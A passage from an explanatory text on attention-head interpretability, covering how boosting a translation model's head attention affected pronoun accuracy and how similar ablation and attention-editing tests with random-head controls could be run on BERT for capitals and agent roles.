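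Some heads were useful for several relations. For example, increasing head 18-6's attention to different kinds of related word improved accuracy in different languages and on different translation problems. For pronouns in English–German translation, raising one of its attention weights to 0.99 increased accuracy from 83.1% to 86.1%. Retraining only the head's queries and keys to attend more to the same word improved accuracy by 2.3 points and hardly changed overall translation quality.

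Increasing a weight shows that more attention to the word could help the model, but not that the model already relies on the head. The researchers mainly tested such increases, and used gradients to choose the heads most likely to respond. Their list of "general-purpose" heads is therefore better evidence of what the heads could do than of what they normally do.

### Testing BERT in the same way

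Of these experiments, only the vector-length measurements and one of the pruning studies used BERT. Most of the other models are text generators with one-directional attention, in which each head's output can directly affect which word comes next. The proportion of shared heads in Llama or Pythia and the size of the effect of disabling them are therefore not estimates for BERT.

The methods are easier to transfer. For capitals, researchers could calculate what each of BERT's heads passes on when it attends to a country, then disable the best candidates and see whether BERT becomes worse at naming capitals. As controls, they would need to disable random heads from the same layers and test BERT on a similar relation, such as languages or continents. The relation should be similar even if it shares many heads with capitals, because a head that supplies both is not selective for either. Since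 BERT can lose many heads without harm, they should also disable the candidates together.

Testing for agents requires a different method. In "The man gave the woman the milk. The person who gave the milk was the ___", researchers could lower the attention from "gave" to "man" in Denning and colleagues' head and raise the attention from "gave" to "woman". If this made BERT more likely to fill the blank with "woman", and the same change in other heads did not, that would be evidence that BERT uses the head to identify the giver. Repeating the test with active and passive sentences would show whether the effect depends on semantic role or word order.
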